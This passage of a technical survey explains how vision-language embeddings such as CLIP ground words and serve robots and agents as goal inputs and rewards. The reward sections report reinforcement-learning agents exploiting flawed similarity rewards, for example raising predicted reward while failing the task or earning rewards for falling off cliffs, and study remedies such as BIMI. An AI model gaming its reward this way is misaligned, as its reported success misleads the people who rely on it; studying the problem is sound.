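*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, 2022) connected a text-trained language model to images. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector x, and a trained matrix W turns x into Wx, which enters the language model as a prompt. The language model stays frozen, so W alone must convert image vectors into input the model can use. Merullo reports competitive performance. A linear map can rotate, stretch or discard parts of a vector but can't do complicated processing, so much of the structure the task required must already have been present in the two models. Separately trained language and image models do have partly similar vector spaces, and the similarity tends to increase with the size of the language model.

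If the image vectors had 1,000 numbers and the language model's input vectors had 4,000, the matrix W would contain four million weights, and setting them would still require images paired with text. Bender and Koller deliberately left such pairs out of their example with the unlabelled photos.

*Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) describes a method that represents simulated objects by how they move in a stacking task, which pictures don't show. A ball rolls off a stack where a cube would stay put, so an object's movement reveals something about its shape. An affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) then connects word vectors with the vectors learned from behaviour. The aim is for learning a word such as "sphere" to help the system with a related word such as "round".

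This comes closer to what a robot needs, but matching a word to an object doesn't provide the movements for handling it. Those movements were the BC-Z robot's main weakness on new tasks. Text may also leave out part of what people know through their senses. Piantadosi and Hill cite studies in which models trained on several kinds of input matched human judgements better than models trained on text alone.

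### When does a matching structure refer?

A match between vectors and colours doesn't prove that the vectors represent colours. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that such matches are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a galaxy, but the match wouldn't explain anything the frog does. Williams argues that a match can ground a representation only if the system uses the match and the system's success depends on it.

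This leaves another explanation for the colour results. BERT's vectors might reflect statistics about colour words, and those statistics happen to resemble the colours. The vectors would then match the colours even if that match did nothing to explain BERT's success at its own task.

Whether a model succeeds depends on its task. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anybody heard about it, a model that still completed "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong if its task was to name the capital, but right if its task was to predict what people write. Williams proposes using a model's training to determine its task. Training on text prediction favours likely words, while later training on human ratings may favour other qualities, such as truth.

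Coelho Mollo and Millière also base their account on training. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding. Applied to "mug", they are:

- referential grounding, which connects the representation of the word to actual mugs
- sensorimotor grounding, which connects it to images of mugs or to the movements for gripping one
- relational grounding, which connects it to other words, such as "cup" and "coffee"
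- communicative grounding, in which two speakers settle what they both mean by "the mug"
- epistemic grounding, which connects it to stored facts about mugs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations. Their main exception is logical words such as "and", whose meaning may lie entirely in how people reason with them. Harnad's own solution was to tie names to sensory features, but they object that this doesn't explain how those features come to be about anything.

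Coelho Mollo and Millière set two requirements for a state inside a system to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state because it carries that information. A text-trained model can meet the first requirement indirectly. For example, its states can carry information about mugs because the people who wrote the text had dealt with mugs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning for factual accuracy can meet the second requirement, because it favours states that help the model give true answers.

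Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough for referential grounding. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which developed internal states that encode the position on the board. When researchers changed those states as if a piece had switched sides, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Ordinary text has few rules as strict as those of a game, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited areas. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but argues that their account leaves the problem unsolved.

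They consider CLIP a poor candidate for reference even though it learned from images, because matching pictures with captions doesn't give its internal states the right kind of function. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps that a robot then carries out. Their account implies that the language model gains no new reference from its connection to the robot, because the robot's successes and failures never change the model. It also implies that a vision-language-action model can gain some, because training on robot actions favours internal states that help it act successfully.

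By the same reasoning, a frozen encoder such as the SHIFTT agent's BERT gains nothing from the agent's training, although the policy might. Whether the agent's vector for "mug" refers to mugs depends on which part of the agent we take to hold the representation. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière leave that question open for systems built from several components.

On this account, one also can't predict much about a robot's performance from whether its model refers to things. A model can refer to mugs and still make mistakes about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that, by chance, has the same weights as a trained one. They conclude that its states would refer to nothing, because it has no history of learning. But a robot using it would fetch a mug just as reliably as one using the trained model.

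## Encoders that place images and sentences in one space, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI trained CLIP's image and text encoders together on captioned pictures, so the cosine between an image vector and a text vector measures how well the two match. CLIP can therefore compare the word "mug" with a camera image, which an encoder trained only on text can't do. From 2021, researchers used CLIP's vectors to search buildings for named objects, to choose what a robot arm should pick up and to label maps. In these systems, CLIP handled the names of objects better than their positions relative to each other.

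### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. They first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly because people write very different things about similar pictures. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a batch to its caption.

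Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of N image-caption pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768.
2. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for each caption. The program scales every vector to length 1, so that dot products equal cosines.
3. The program computes the cosine between every image and every caption. Of these N² scores, N belong to real pairs.
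4. It adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the real pairs relative to the others.

If x_i is the vector of image i and y_j is the vector of caption j, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / (exp(x_i · y₁ / τ) + … + exp(x_i · y_N / τ)) ]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption, and the denominator sums over all the captions in the batch. The temperature τ determines how strongly the probabilities respond to small differences in cosine. Training also adjusts τ, which ended at 0.01. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the batch. CLIP's loss is the average of the two losses over the batch.

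Suppose a batch contains only two photos and two captions, with these made-up cosines:

| | "a mug on a tray" | "a dog on a beach" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the mug | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Photo of the dog | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Dividing by τ turns the mug photo's scores into 30 and 27. The probability of the right caption is e³⁰/(e³⁰ + e²⁷), or about 0.95, which gives a loss of 0.05. For the dog photo, the probability is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01. For matching each caption to its photo, both probabilities are 0.98 and both losses are 0.02. The average of the four losses is about 0.02. Without the division by τ, the probability of the right caption for the mug photo would be only 0.51.

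After training, CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible categories and choosing the closest. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 categories, it matched the accuracy of an earlier network, ResNet-50, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train ResNet-50.

### What the loss doesn't reward

In the example, the encoders can keep the loss low just by distinguishing mugs from dogs. Encoding that the mug is on the tray would barely lower it further. If the other caption were "a mug beside a tray", the encoders would need to encode the mug's position to keep the loss low, because the two captions differ in nothing else.

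Captions that closely resemble the correct one are rare in a random batch. Radford and colleagues used 500,000 search terms to collect image-caption pairs, keeping at most 20,000 per term. If "mug" was one of the terms and reached the limit, an average batch would contain fewer than two of its pairs. The main object's name is therefore often enough to identify the right caption, which may help explain why CLIP does poorly on tests of word order and negation.

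### The gap between image and text vectors

The loss depends only on differences between cosines, so subtracting 0.2 from every number in the table would leave the probabilities unchanged. A caption's vector can therefore be far from its image's vector if the other captions' vectors are even farther away.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, encoded 5,000 captioned photos with CLIP and found the images in one region of the space and the captions in another, a separation they called the modality gap. The distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector was 0.82, which is large for vectors of length 1.

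Liang and colleagues found such a gap even in untrained models. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones. They argue that contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap more to contrastive training, because a gap remained in an experiment designed to remove the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further explanations from other researchers, including mismatched pairs and too little training.

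The gap does little harm when an agent compares several texts with one image, since it lowers all the scores by similar amounts. It can distort the ranking when a single search covers both images and texts. The mug photo might have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the dog photo but only 0.3 with its own caption, so a search for its nearest neighbour would return the dog photo instead of the caption.

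It is unclear whether closing the gap between image and text embeddings improves a model. Liang and colleagues found that widening it made CLIP more accurate on some classification tests, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* cites two attempts to narrow it after training that could worsen performance. In July 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* still described a pronounced gap as common in CLIP-style models.

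### Searching an unfamiliar building

An early use of CLIP in agents was to find an object from its name alone. In *CoWs on Pasture*, Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) built CLIP on Wheels, a simulated robot whose standard version had no navigation training. It maps the floor with a depth camera and repeatedly heads for the edge of the explored area, comparing the camera image with the goal text as it moves. In one version, CLIP scores nine patches of the image separately, so a high score also indicates where the object is. When a score passes a threshold, the robot drives to that spot and stops.

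The researchers tested it on 2,520 searches in 15 simulated rooms. The robot succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the right object with the object in view. They also tried a detector called OWL-ViT, which is a CLIP-like model with further training to locate objects. The success rates, with figures for common objects from a separate test, were:

| Goal | CLIP on nine patches | Detector |
|---|---|---|
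| Common objects | 20.3% | 26.7% |
| Uncommon objects, such as "tie-dye surfboard" | 18.1% | 32.8% |
| Described by appearance | 13.3% | 26.4% |
| Described by position | 13.3% | 19.4% |
| Described by appearance, with a second object of the same kind | 8.6% | 19.4% |
| Described by position, with a second object of the same kind | 10.8% | 16.1% |

With the detector, the robot found uncommon objects more often than common ones. Gadre and colleagues suggest that this is because uncommon objects still appear in large collections of captioned images. Switching to the detector helped much more when the goal described an object's appearance than when it described its position.

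The rows with a second object test whether the robot uses the description, for example by going to the red apple when there is also a green one. A robot that ignored the colour and went to the first apple it noticed would be right about half the time, so the detector's 19.4% is weak evidence that "red" made any difference. The encoders did not cause all the failures, since the robot often never got the target into view.

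These scores are now mainly of historical interest. On the test with common objects, an agent trained with labelled examples had already reached 66.4%. *Reliable Semantic Understanding for Real World Zero-shot Object Goal Navigation* (2024) later reported 35.2% for a method without such training.

In *ZSON*, Majumdar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) trained a navigation policy without using any object names. They gave a simulated agent the CLIP image vector of a photo taken somewhere in a scanned building and rewarded it for reaching that spot and facing the right way. For the test, they replaced the image vector with the CLIP text vector of a word such as "sofa". The policy could still use the text vectors, despite the gap between them and the image vectors it had trained on.

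In one set of buildings, the agent found the named object 31.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for an earlier method that learned its own space for goal images and then mapped object names into it. When Majumdar and colleagues used the same training buildings and the same kind of camera encoder as the earlier method, their agent scored 15.3%, so CLIP's shared space accounted for 4 percentage points of the gain. The other 16 came from pre-training the camera encoder and from training in 800 buildings instead of 72.

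In a few trial runs in one house, the agent went to the kitchen for "kitchen sink" and to the bathroom for "bathroom sink". It also went to the kitchen for "sink and a stove", but it could have done this without understanding "and", because stoves and kitchens appear together in photos as they do in text. Majumdar and colleagues expect the agent to struggle with a stove in a bedroom.

### Choosing where to pick and place

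To put a pink block in an orange bowl, a robot arm must recognise the objects by name and locate them exactly. *CLIPort* (Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox, 2021) uses a policy with two streams. One uses CLIP's frozen encoders and multiplies the features at each place in the image by features computed from the instruction vector. The other learns from scratch, using colour and depth images. Together they score every pixel as a place to pick something up, and then every position as a place to put it down. The arm picks and places at the positions with the highest scores. The policy learns by imitating demonstrations.

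The researchers tested it on new colours, such as pink and orange, mixed with some familiar ones. After 1,000 demonstrations of putting blocks in bowls, the average scores out of 100, with partial credit, were:

| Policy | Familiar colours | New colours |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.7 | 18.7 |
| BERT and an image encoder trained without captions | 91.8 | 23.8 |
| CLIPort, trained on this task | 100 | 25.0 |
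| CLIPort, trained on ten tasks | 100 | 45.8 |
| The same, with the new colours in the other nine tasks | – | 75.7 |

CLIP must have processed many captions containing "pink", but this hardly helped the policy trained on a single task. More demonstrations didn't help either, since the same policy had scored 37.3 after only 100. The last two rows use the same frozen encoders, so the rise from 45.8 to 75.7 came from the layers trained on robot data, which had to learn how to use the colour information in CLIP's vectors.

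On a real robot arm, the policy sometimes learned accidental patterns from its small training set. In the only demonstration with yellow blocks, the blocks went into a blue bowl, and the robot then had trouble putting yellow blocks in bowls of other colours. Adding one or two demonstrations with other bowls was enough to make the policy use the instruction.

### Matching an instruction to a change

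CLIP compares text with a single image, but many instructions describe a change. If somebody says "move the pan to the left", a photo of the pan at its destination doesn't show whether it has moved. Myers, He and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following*, therefore trained a system called GRIF to match an instruction ℓ with a pair of images, one from the start of a robot's attempt (s) and one from the end (g). The score is

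cos(f(ℓ), h(s, g))

where f is the instruction encoder and h is the encoder for the image pair. They trained both with CLIP's kind of loss, on 7,000 recorded attempts with written instructions.

The encoder h is CLIP's image encoder, modified to accept two images at once, the start and the goal. Its first layer has a copy of the original weights for each image, with every weight halved. Before further training, this layer therefore outputs the average of what the original layer would have produced for each image separately. Swapping start and goal does not change the average, so at this stage h gives the same vector for a pan that moves left and for one that moves back to the right. The encoder has to learn the direction of a change from the robot's data.

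The choice of negative examples, the non-matching pairs in each batch, caused a further problem. In *Goal representations for instruction following*, a blog post about the work, He and Myers (2023) explain that they first drew these at random from the whole dataset, which covers 24 kitchen, sink and tabletop environments, so most came from other scenes. The encoders could match "put the spoon on the towel" to the right images by detecting a spoon and a towel, whatever the robot had done with them. As a result, the vectors often matched instructions to scenes regardless of the task.

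To fix this, the researchers drew half of each batch of 256 at random and took the other half in the order in which the dataset stores the attempts, which keeps attempts from the same scene together. The batch might then also contain an attempt in which the robot puts a mushroom in a pot while the same spoon and towel lie on the table. The objects in the scene are no longer enough to identify the right pair, so the loss rewards encoding what changed.

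The same policy can follow instructions and imitate attempts that have no written instruction, because h(s, g) can replace the missing f(ℓ), so the researchers could train it on another 47,000 attempts. They tested it on 15 instructions with a real robot arm. The paper calls all of them unseen, while the blog post says some were well represented in the training data. GRIF did significantly better than every other method on eight instructions and about as well as the next best on the rest. It moved the pan to the front in all ten attempts, while a version of the BC-Z method never did. When asked to put the pan on the towel, GRIF succeeded eight times and the BC-Z version nine.

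A version of GRIF that matched instructions with the goal image alone failed almost completely. Even the full method is poorly suited to an instruction such as "pour the water slowly", because pouring fast can produce the same start and goal images.

### Searching for a goal pose

*Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models* (Cachet, Dance and Sigaud, 2024) introduces Text2Control, developed for a simulated humanoid with a cube. The method first searches for a pose that fits the text, then passes that pose to a policy that has learned to reach any given pose.

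The researchers generated 2.5 million configurations of the humanoid and the cube, rendered each from three sides, and averaged the image vectors from EVA-02, a large CLIP-style model. When somebody types "holding a blue box", the program compares the text vector with all the stored vectors, which takes about 15 milliseconds. It can then adjust the best matches to raise their scores. The policy never receives the text. It learns from a reward for getting closer to a goal pose, measured in ordinary distance.

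The three views prevent some misleading matches. From the front, the humanoid can appear to hold a box that is far away. Averaging the views lowers the score of such a pose, because the side views show the distance.

Cachet and colleagues compared Text2Control with a policy that received the text vector directly and learned from the image-text score. Text2Control did better on 205 of 256 tasks that were new to that policy. The measure was also based on the image-text score, so the result shows that the humanoid reached poses the encoder rated highly but does not establish that it did what the text asked. One advantage of Text2Control is that a person can look at the chosen pose and tell whether the search or the movement went wrong.

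A stored pose can't represent an activity such as juggling. Cachet and colleagues also used only one cube, because the image-text models of the time were poor at recognizing how several objects relate.

### Maps that people can query in words

Another way to handle such relations is to calculate them from coordinates. *Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation* (Huang, Mees and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that does this, called VLMaps. A robot first records a building with a depth camera, and an image encoder called LSeg gives every pixel a vector in CLIP's space. The program then matches each pixel to a square of the floor plan and stores the average vector for each square.

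To find a sofa, the program compares every square with a list of words such as "chair", "sofa", "table" and "other", and labels the square with the best match. The result therefore depends on the other words on the list. A drawback of averaging is that a square with a mug on a table gets a mixture of the two.

The embeddings only locate the objects. Given "move to the left side of the counter", a language model writes a short program that calls a function for moving to the left of an object. The function looks up the counter on the map and adds an offset that a programmer defined.

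In simulation, a robot using VLMaps had to visit four objects in a row. It reached the first 59% of the time and all four 15% of the time, compared with 42% and 3% for CLIP on Wheels. With a correctly labelled map, these figures rose to 91% and 67%, so most of the errors came from locating the objects. In a smaller test with goals such as "east of the table", the robot reached the first goal 62% of the time with VLMaps and 76% with the correctly labelled map. The system couldn't tell similar objects apart in a cluttered scene.

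More recent maps accept other kinds of query. *Multimodal Spatial Language Maps for Robot Navigation and Manipulation* (2025) adds sound to VLMaps. A person can send a robot to the place where it recorded a baby crying, or show it a photo of where to go. ConceptFusion, described in *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), also accepts text, images and sound. Sound and image queries give people more ways to specify a place, but they don't by themselves make the embeddings more precise about colours or positions. The 2025 system, like VLMaps, uses the map's geometry to work out positions such as "to the left of the sofa".

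## Similarity between camera images and the goal used as a reward, 2017 to 2026

CLIP's score for how well a camera image matches the goal text can also serve as an agent's reward. A simulated humanoid trained with this reward learned to kneel from a one-sentence goal. However, some robots trained with more recent image-based rewards have learned to open the wrong drawer.

An embedding has to be more reliable as a reward than as an input. A policy that receives a flawed goal vector can learn to work around the flaws, because a separate reward shows which actions succeeded. When the similarity score is itself the reward, nothing in training corrects its errors, and the agent learns to do whatever scores high. Suppose an agent has to put a mug on a tray, and 1 in 10,000 random attempts succeeds while 1 in 1,000 fails but is scored as a success. The score is right about 99.9% of the time, but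 the agent is rewarded for failing ten times as often as for succeeding, and each false reward makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

In 2018, some researchers hoped that goals stated in ordinary language would help learned rewards generalise in ways people could predict. They also knew the danger from Atari games, where agents trained against a fixed learned reward had found ways to raise the predicted reward while their actual score collapsed.

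### An Atari agent with a list of instructions

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and avoid a skull before earning the first points, and agents trained only on the game score usually earned none. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) gave their agent a list of instructions such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Get the key". One network turned each pair of screen images into a vector of ten numbers, and another turned the current instruction into a vector of the same length. When the dot product of the two vectors was positive, the agent received an extra reward and moved on to the next instruction.

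They chose the dot product over cosine similarity because many sentences can be true of one image. For example, if "the player is on the ladder" has the vector (1, 0), an image that shows only this might also have the vector (1, 0), while an image in which the player is on the ladder and close to the key might have (1, 1). The dot product with the sentence is 1 in both cases, but the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71. Cosine similarity therefore lowers an image's score for containing things the instruction doesn't mention, as almost every camera image does.

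They first tried the embedding on the game Breakout, with sentences such as "The ball is to the right of the paddle". When they represented each sentence as an unordered set of words, the system did barely better than one that ignored the images. Networks that processed the words in order had an error rate of about 4%.

After 10 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, Kaplan and colleagues' agent scored 500 points, compared with 0.1 for the same kind of agent without instructions. After 60 million frames, it scored 3,500. It had a lot of help, including 21 instructions for the first room alone and networks trained on 15,000 labelled frames from the same game. The result shows that rewards for following instructions can guide exploration, but it provides little evidence about pre-trained embeddings, because Kaplan and colleagues trained theirs for the game.

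### CLIP's score as the only reward

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP without any further training. Their reward for a state s is

R(s) = cos(f(l), h(s))

where l is a sentence describing the goal, f is CLIP's text encoder, and h(s) is the vector that CLIP's image encoder gives to a picture of the state. They trained a simulated humanoid with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" and no other reward. One of the researchers then watched 100 attempts at each task and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the time.

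| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

Five of the eight sentences led to perfect scores, which is impressive because writing a rule for the lotus position would be awkward. These scores are the best case, since each comes from the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs.

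The three weaker results probably have different causes. The humanoid has round feet, so standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator with any reward. With its hands on its hips or its arms crossed, it looks much like it does when standing normally, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish such similar poses. The success rates don't show whether the image vectors failed to encode the arms' position or encoded it in a way that hardly affected the cosine similarity.

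### The baseline prompt

Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a way to reduce the influence of irrelevant parts of the image. It uses a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Scale all vectors to length 1, and call the goal vector g, the baseline vector b and the image vector s. Draw a straight line through b and g, and let p be the point on that line closest to s. The reward is

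R = 1 − ½ |αp + (1 − α)s − g|²

where α is a number from 0 to 1. When α is 0, this is 1 − ½|s − g|², which equals the ordinary cosine because s and g both have length 1. The step from s to p is at right angles to the line, so Pythagoras's theorem splits the formula into two parts:

R = 1 − ½ ( |p − g|² + (1 − α)² |s − p|² )

The first part measures how far the image is from the goal along the line from baseline to goal. The second part contains everything else about the image and shrinks as α rises.

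Here is a made-up example in which the third number stands for the background. Let b = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). An image of the robot kneeling in front of a busy background has the vector (0.36, 0.48, 0.8), and an image of it standing in front of a plainer one has (0.64, 0.48, 0.6). The closest point for the kneeling image is 80% of the way from b to g, while for the standing image it is only 10% of the way. The rewards are:

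| α | Kneeling image | Standing image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary cosine) | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.968 |

Ordinary cosine similarity gives the standing robot the higher reward because its background is plainer. Full projection corrects the ranking, but with projection only halfway, the background still determines which image gets the higher reward. The method resembles the neuron that distinguished "forward" from "backward" by subtracting one word vector from the other.

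α is adjustable because the line between the two sentence embeddings may not capture everything that matters about the goal. In the experiments, most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme. On the kneeling task, the baseline brought the reward closer to human judgements, especially for smaller versions of CLIP. All of the humanoid success rates above come from using the ordinary cosine similarity as the reward.

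### Realistic pictures and larger encoders

CLIP learned from pictures on the internet, which look different from simple computer graphics. Rocamonde and colleagues tested whether this difference affects the reward in MountainCar, a standard task in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. In the original version, drawn with plain lines, the reward was highest roughly at the top but varied erratically on the way up, and the agent failed to learn the task. After they added realistic textures to the hill and the car, agents succeeded every time with most values of α.

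The humanoid's success also depended on the scene's textures and the camera position. With the simulator's original graphics and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The goal sentence stayed the same, so the improvement came from images that CLIP's image encoder could represent better.

The size of the encoder had an even larger effect. Of four versions of CLIP, only the largest taught the humanoid to kneel. It reached 100%, and the other three reached 0%. Rocamonde and colleagues also compared each version's scores with human labels of which images showed the goal, using

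distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores and the labels. The distance is 0 for perfect correlation and 0.71 for none. It fell steadily as the encoders grew, so the reward was improving long before any agent learned to kneel. They concluded that future models would overcome most of the limitations they had found. Their evidence on size comes from a single task with two training runs per model, though, and the humanoid was alone in the scene, so it had no opportunity to act on the wrong object.

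### Comparing the goal with alternatives

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind developed a stricter reward in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*. Their program computes the cosine similarity of the image to the goal and to each of a fixed list of other goals. It converts these similarities into probabilities as CLIP's training does, with the other goals in place of the other captions. If the goal's probability exceeds a threshold, the reward is 1 and the attempt ends. Otherwise the reward is 0.

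Suppose the goal is "the mug is on the tray", but the image shows the cup on the tray. The image's cosine similarity is 0.29 with the goal, 0.30 with "the cup is on the tray" and 0.22 with "the drawer is open". With CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the goal gets a probability of 0.27 and the agent receives no reward. If the list of alternatives doesn't mention the cup, the probability rises above 0.99 and the agent receives a false reward. The method therefore works best when the list includes the mistakes that the agent is likely to make. Baumli and colleagues drew their alternatives from goals that were achievable in the same environment.

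Agents trained with a CLIP-based reward learned to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on an emulated Android phone. Their actual success rose with the reward, although the reward overstated it. Enlarging the reward model from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate and the agents more successful. Wording the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because captions describe pictures and rarely give commands.

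Baumli and colleagues saw no case in which the reward kept rising while success fell, but they note that this holds only for the amount of training they did. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learned from a vision-language model that judged in each frame whether a robot had finished assembling a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

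### False rewards and missed rewards

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* argues on theoretical grounds that false positives do more harm than missed rewards. It treats the similarity reward as an estimate, h(s), of how much reward the agent can still earn from state s. If finishing the task earns 1, ten steps remain and each step multiplies that value by 0.9, the correct estimate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A false positive makes the agent seem closer to finishing, so if only two steps appeared to remain, the estimate would rise to 0.81.

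An estimate is pessimistic if, in every state,

h(s) ≤ the highest value over all actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ E(h(s′)) ]

where s′ is the next state and E(h(s′)) is its average estimate. In other words, no state looks better than its best next step can justify. For pessimistic estimates, the researchers derive an upper limit on how much the estimate can distort learning. Overestimates add a second source of error that can feed on itself, since the agent is drawn to states that look too good and then finds more of them.

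The argument assumes that each instruction corresponds to definite states and that the instructions lead fairly directly to the goal. It also compares only upper limits, and a higher limit doesn't prove that learning will be slower. An estimate of zero everywhere is pessimistic too, but it gives the agent no guidance. The argument therefore shows why false positives can be dangerous, but not that a designer should always prefer to miss real successes.

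The researchers tested the idea in Montezuma's Revenge with artificial reward models. Because these models used the game's internal data, the researchers could control the errors exactly. The agents also received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, unless otherwise noted in the table. The success rate is how often the agent left through the right door, and the learning score is higher when the agent collected more reward during training.

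| Instruction reward | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Perfect, without the exploration bonus | 0.287 | 100% |
| Also pays a little for getting close to the target | 0.183 | 73% |
| Ignores the order of the instructions | 0.051 | 17% |

Having no instruction reward, which is like missing every success, did far less damage than either kind of false positive. When the agent could earn rewards for the instructions in any order, it kept walking towards the exit to earn the reward for the last one, but it couldn't open the door without the key. Even the perfect reward helped only slightly. With the exploration bonus alone, the agent found a shortcut that the instructions didn't mention.

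In a second experiment, the researchers either removed a given percentage of the real rewards or added small false ones across the same percentage of the map. The false rewards again did more harm, but this comparison is less fair. A map has many more locations than an instruction list has targets, so the same percentage produces many more false rewards than missing ones.

### Testing CLIP with altered recordings

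The team next tested reward models built on CLIP and on X-CLIP, a related model for video. They first trained these further on recordings of expert play, with about 80,000 examples each for Crafter and for Minigrid, a game of simple coloured shapes, and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. They then altered matching pairs of recordings and instructions in several ways:

- playing the recording backwards
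- adding "do not" to the instruction
- joining two recordings and their two instructions, then swapping the order of one pair
- joining them in the same way, then cutting one part from either the recordings or the instructions.

The altered pairs still received high scores. Some of these scores were arguably correct, since a recording of an agent doing two things fulfils an instruction that mentions only the first. But a robot that only picks up a tool has not fulfilled "pick up a tool, then fix a machine".

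In the games, agents using these rewards did worse than agents with only an exploration bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, they earned rewards for falling off cliffs. The reward models still gave false positives even though their training had included altered pairs as negative examples. On recorded test data from Crafter, about 98% of the rewards from the CLIP models were correct, but those recordings were of expert play, and an agent in training spends most of its time in situations that an expert would avoid.

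### A one-off reward with a penalty for frequency

The remedy in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, called BIMI (Binary Mutual Information), has two parts. The first replaces the continuous score with a single reward, paid once when the similarity passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 90% of known correct examples would pass. The second part lowers the reward for an instruction that the model reports as fulfilled too often. Together they give

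R = max(m − q, 0)

where m is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 otherwise, and q is the share of recent time steps in which the model judged the instruction fulfilled. If the model detected "climb the ladder" in 60% of those steps, the reward would be only 0.4. At 2%, it would be 0.98.

The table shows results for a CLIP reward based on the latest frame. The scores combine the success rates on the sub-tasks and are comparable only within a column.

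| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| CLIP | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| CLIP, one-off reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| CLIP, full BIMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| CLIP and exploration bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Full BIMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

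Averaged over the three games, BIMI improved this reward by 67% and improved a second reward, based on longer stretches of play, by 22%. Most of the gain came from Minigrid, where the original reward was very poor. Even there, BIMI with the exploration bonus did little better than the exploration bonus alone. The strongest result was in Montezuma's Revenge, where the combination scored 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the exploration bonus alone.

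In Crafter, the agent did worse with every CLIP reward than with no added reward. The frequency penalty made things worse because the player has to eat and drink repeatedly to survive. The fixed list of instructions also didn't cover what to do during a zombie attack. The Crafter scores are therefore weak evidence about whether similarity works as a reward.

A threshold can only help if correct behaviour tends to score higher than incorrect behaviour. *VLAW* (2026) used a vision-language model to judge whether robots had succeeded, and found that its yes-or-no answers counted too many failures as successes. Requiring a probability of at least 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced these false positives among 40 hand-checked attempts.

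### Subtracting the first frame

Reward-Zero, the 2026 method that Zhang and colleagues tested against captioning, uses CLIP in a different way. Its score for an image s is

Φ(s) = 0.7 cos(image s, goal text) − 0.3 cos(image s, first image)

The second term lowers the score of images that still look like the start of the attempt. It was only slightly more accurate than captioning (72% against 67%) but about 400 times as fast, which makes it practical to compute a reward many times during an attempt.

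The score was also higher at the end than at the start in all six test recordings. Some of this increase may be unrelated to the goal. The first image has a cosine of 1 with itself, so any visible change raises the score. If a later image has a cosine of 0.9 with the first, the second term alone adds 0.03. Knocking the cube off the table could cause that increase, as could moving it to its target. Zhang and colleagues tested only successful recordings, so their test couldn't detect such false positives.

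The score rose at every step in only two of the six recordings. Small objects caused the most trouble. In one task, the peg is about seven pixels long in the image that CLIP receives. The encoder divides that image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so the whole peg can fit inside one square. A higher-resolution encoder might solve this problem by keeping detail that is now lost before the image is compared with the goal.

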